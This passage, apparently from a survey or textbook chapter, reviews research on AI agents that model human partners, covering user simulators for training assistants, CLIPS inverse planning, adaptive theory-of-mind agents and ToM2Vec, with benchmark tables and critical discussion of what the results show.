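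In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran a conversational counterpart to Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked study. They trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users, then tested the trained copies with real people.

All the simulators came from the same language model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters:

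- The role-player followed a prompt to act as a user, including instructions to be vague at first and make occasional mistakes.
- The role-player with real openings began each conversation with a real user's first message and then continued by itself.
- The role-player with personalities also used real openings, and its prompt sometimes asked for an impatient user, a careless typist or someone who asks off-topic questions.
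- The user clone had further training on about 269,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with OpenAI models. It also used real openings.

The extra training lowered the clone's cross-entropy on real users' messages from 2.01 to 1.44 per token (a word or part of a word). It also taught the clone to end conversations at about the right time, which the role-players almost never did. But the clone sometimes repeated its previous message, much as the Overcooked clones kept walking into each other. The researchers used a similar remedy, generating another message with more randomness.

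The assistant began as a smaller Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. In each practice conversation, the simulator received a summary of the user's goal, which the assistant had to infer from the messages. After at most five exchanges, two other language models that knew the goal scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and reinforcement learning trained the assistant to increase that score. Only the simulator differed between conditions.

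In the human test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with AI help. Each person saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns, chose the better one each time and continued from it. A tie counts as half a win in the table.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the user clone, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
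| Trained with the user clone, against trained with the role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |
| Trained with the role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |

Training with the role-player raised the assistant's score with it from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 but had no detectable benefit for people, so the assistant had mostly learned to do well with the role-player.

The researchers also tested the assistants with other simulators and on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the last reply. Each conversation has a checklist of things a good reply should do. The table shows the share of checklist items each assistant satisfied and its score with two of the simulators.

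| Assistant's training | WildBench | With the role-player | With the user clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Role-player | 53.6% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-player with real openings | 56.6% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| Role-player with personalities | 57.7% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| User clone | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.5 |
| Single replies in real conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 87.8 | 80.9 |

The assistant trained with the user clone did best with every simulator, including the role-players it had not been trained with. It also did best with a second clone, trained on later conversations with different AI models. Its advantage on WildBench was largest in creative writing, and there was no significant difference in math or coding, where a good answer depends less on the user.

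The human test doesn't show that the clone's realistic replies caused the whole improvement. It compared the user clone only with the plain role-player, which also invented its opening messages. On WildBench, giving the role-player real openings closed 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the two.

The assistant in the last row of the table trained without any simulator. It wrote one reply at a time in recorded conversations with real users, and the same judges scored each reply. On WildBench it matched the assistant trained with the user clone. WildBench tests single replies, which suits this kind of training. In full conversations with the five test simulators, the clone-trained assistant scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. The human test left out the assistant trained without a simulator, so it can't show whether training on simulated conversations adds anything for real users.

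Making the simulator larger helped only when it had learned from real users. When newer and larger models role-played users with personalities, the WildBench score rose from 57.7% to at most 59.2%. With user clones of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the scores were 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%, and the larger clones also predicted users' messages better. This fits the finding by Zhou and colleagues that a more capable model doesn't necessarily play a more realistic customer.

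Yet the simulators trained specifically to behave like people scored poorly in their customer-service study. UserLM-8B was trained on WildChat in much the same way as the user clone, but it scored only 62.0 on the index and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The cause is probably distribution shift, since WildChat contains people asking a chatbot for help, often with writing or code, while τ-bench requires a customer to follow detailed instructions about a booking or an order. Suh and colleagues expect their own clone to struggle on τ-bench for the same reason. Because a language model can write fluently in almost any situation, it is harder to notice when the situation is unlike the human data it was trained on.

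### Combining inverse planning with a language model

A language model can also be one part of a structured human model. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built such a system, CLIPS, in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. It helps people who give ambiguous instructions, such as "Can you get the other key?" CLIPS assumes that the person has a goal, makes a joint plan for both partners, and acts and speaks according to that plan. In simplified form, it computes

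P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) · P(actions | goal) · P(words | goal)

A planner supplies the probability of the actions, as in ordinary inverse planning. The language model estimates how likely the person would be to say these words if they had a particular plan. Using a language model for this is much easier than listing by hand everything a person might say.

Suppose a person has one of three equally likely goals. Their steps have probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.05 under the three goals, and their words have probabilities of 0.05, 0.40 and 0.40. The steps alone leave the first two goals tied at 47%, and the words alone do the same for the last two. Together, the steps and words raise the probability of the second goal to 80%. CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that are still possible, so it can help before it is certain of the goal.

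Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the system in a puzzle game with doors, keys and gems and in simulated household tasks. It was significantly more accurate and more helpful than GPT-4V, a general model that had to work out both the goal and how to help by itself. It also beat a language model that followed instructions literally and inverse planning that used only one source of evidence. Its judgments closely matched those of human raters, but the raters judged prepared scenarios and did not work with the assistant.

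The comparison with literal instruction following and single-source inverse planning is more informative than the one with GPT-4V, because it shows that combining words and actions helped. CLIPS outperformed GPT-4V partly because it was given an exact model of the game and did not have to infer the rules and layout. GPT-4V also dates from 2023, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models.

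### Matching a partner's depth of reasoning

Two cooks who reason equally deeply about each other can go for the same dish. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with language-model agents in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*. In their simplest game, two agents choose A or B for 15 rounds and earn 5 points whenever they choose differently. If two level-1 agents have both just chosen A, each expects the other to switch, so both stay with A and fail again.

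Mu and colleagues also used a kitchen based on Cramped Room, which they made symmetrical so that the cooks would get in each other's way. The table shows the results for agents with fixed levels. In the choice game, each agent remembered only the previous round. An unfinished kitchen game counts as 100 steps.

| Levels of the two agents | Choice game, points out of 75 | Kitchen, average steps |
|---|---|---|
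| 0 and 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 95–99 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 49–51 |

Pairs of agents did well when their reasoning levels were one apart. Deeper reasoning alone didn't help much. Two level-2 agents reasoned more deeply than a level-0 agent paired with a level-1 agent, but took almost twice as long on the kitchen task.

The study's adaptive agent, A-ToM, simulates a level-0, a level-1 and a level-2 partner at every step and compares how well each predicts the real partner. One version always uses the level with the fewest mistakes so far. Another gives each level a weight, divides that weight by e after each wrong prediction, and picks a level with probability proportional to its weight. If the weights start out equal and only level 1 predicts the first move correctly, its chance of being picked rises from 33% to 58%.

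With fixed-level partners, the adaptive agents took 44 to 58 steps in the kitchen, close to the number that well-matched pairs took. The version that always follows the best level scored zero in the choice game when paired with a copy of itself, because both agents kept adjusting at the same time. The randomized version averaged 68 points when paired with a copy of itself.

Most of the partners were agents built on the same language model, Llama 3.3. The others were a simple planner and an agent from population-based training, so none was human. The better adaptive agent averaged 48.1 steps in the kitchen task across different partners, compared with 49.1 for the population-trained agent and 56.0 for the level-1 agent. It therefore showed a clear gain over fixed reasoning levels, but a gain of only about one step over ordinary reinforcement learning.

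The benefit may be smaller with people. In a version of the choice game with three options and more random agents, mismatched pairs did much better than before, and one of the matched pairs averaged only 46.5 points. People are also inconsistent, and most kitchens are less symmetrical than this one.

### Predicting a partner's thoughts without words

An agent that writes "my partner will fetch a dish" commits to one guess. In *TOM2VEC*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) instead trained an agent to encode its partner's thinking as ten vectors (lists of numbers), which can in principle represent several possibilities at once.

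During training, two copies of the language model Qwen3-8B play together, and each reasons in text before acting. The method takes ten snapshots of the partner's internal activity while it reasons. It then trains the main agent to predict these snapshots from what the main agent itself can observe, by minimizing

1 − (1/10) · Σ cos(ẑ_k, z_k)

Here z_k is a snapshot and ẑ_k is the agent's prediction of it. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The training uses no reward from the game. When the agent plays, it first produces its ten vectors, then reasons and acts with them as part of its input.

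Sivakumaran and colleagues tested ToM2Vec in three of the standard Overcooked kitchens, with an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B as the partner. They compared ToM2Vec with several other ways of improving the same model.

| Agent | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 94.7 | – |
| Prompted to think about its partner | 96.4 | 1.7 |
| Trained to describe its partner's reasoning in words | 97.6 | 2.9 |
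| Reasons three times and takes the majority choice | 98.7 | 4.0 |
| Estimates its partner's depth of reasoning (A-ToM) | 98.9 | 4.2 |
| ToM2Vec | 106.7 | 12.0 |
| Told its partner's real intention and next action | 117.7 | 23.0 |

ToM2Vec also raised the share of successful deals in a six-party negotiation from 62% to 71%, although a prompt to think about the other parties reached 68%. In Hanabi, it raised the score from 8.9 to 11.3 out of 25. In Overcooked, the training carried over to unfamiliar language models, with average gains of 17.3 points with GPT-5.4 as the partner and 8.3 with Gemma 4. These experiments also had no human partners.

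### Partner inference or extra computation?

An agent that reasons about its partner also does more reasoning overall, so a higher score alone doesn't show that it understood the partner better. The majority-vote agent in the table controls for this. It reasons three times as much, with no special attention to its partner, and gained 4.0 points, which is more than prompting gained and almost exactly as much as A-ToM. Extra computation could therefore account for the whole benefit of both methods in these kitchens. This doesn't contradict the results of Mu and colleagues, who designed their kitchen to make the partner's depth of reasoning matter. Their adaptive agent did about as well as an agent already at the right level, so most of its gain probably came from identifying its partner's level.

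ToM2Vec's 12.0-point gain most likely comes from better knowledge of the partner. When Sivakumaran and colleagues asked the agents multiple-choice questions about their partners, ToM2Vec raised accuracy from 55% to 64% on the partner's next action and from 42% to 52% on what the partner believed the agent was doing. Extra computation is a poor explanation for the gain, since ten vectors add little to the text the agent writes anyway. Training on a partner's reasoning isn't a sufficient explanation either, because an agent that learned to put this reasoning into words gained only 2.9 points. The training might still have improved the agent's reasoning more generally. Training an agent in the same way to predict vectors unrelated to its partner would help to rule that out.

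Ni and colleagues ran this kind of control in their signaling game, where the agent infers what its partner intends and picks a matching specialist. The agent did worse when it picked a specialist at random, so the benefit came from the inference as well as from having specialists available.

Extending these results to people is hardest for ToM2Vec, because its training requires the partner's internal activity in the same format as the agent's own. A person can't provide that, so the agent would have to learn from language models, which would work only if people think similarly enough. The gains with GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 show that some transfer is possible, but those partners also write out a plan and follow it, whereas people can get bored or distracted partway through a task.
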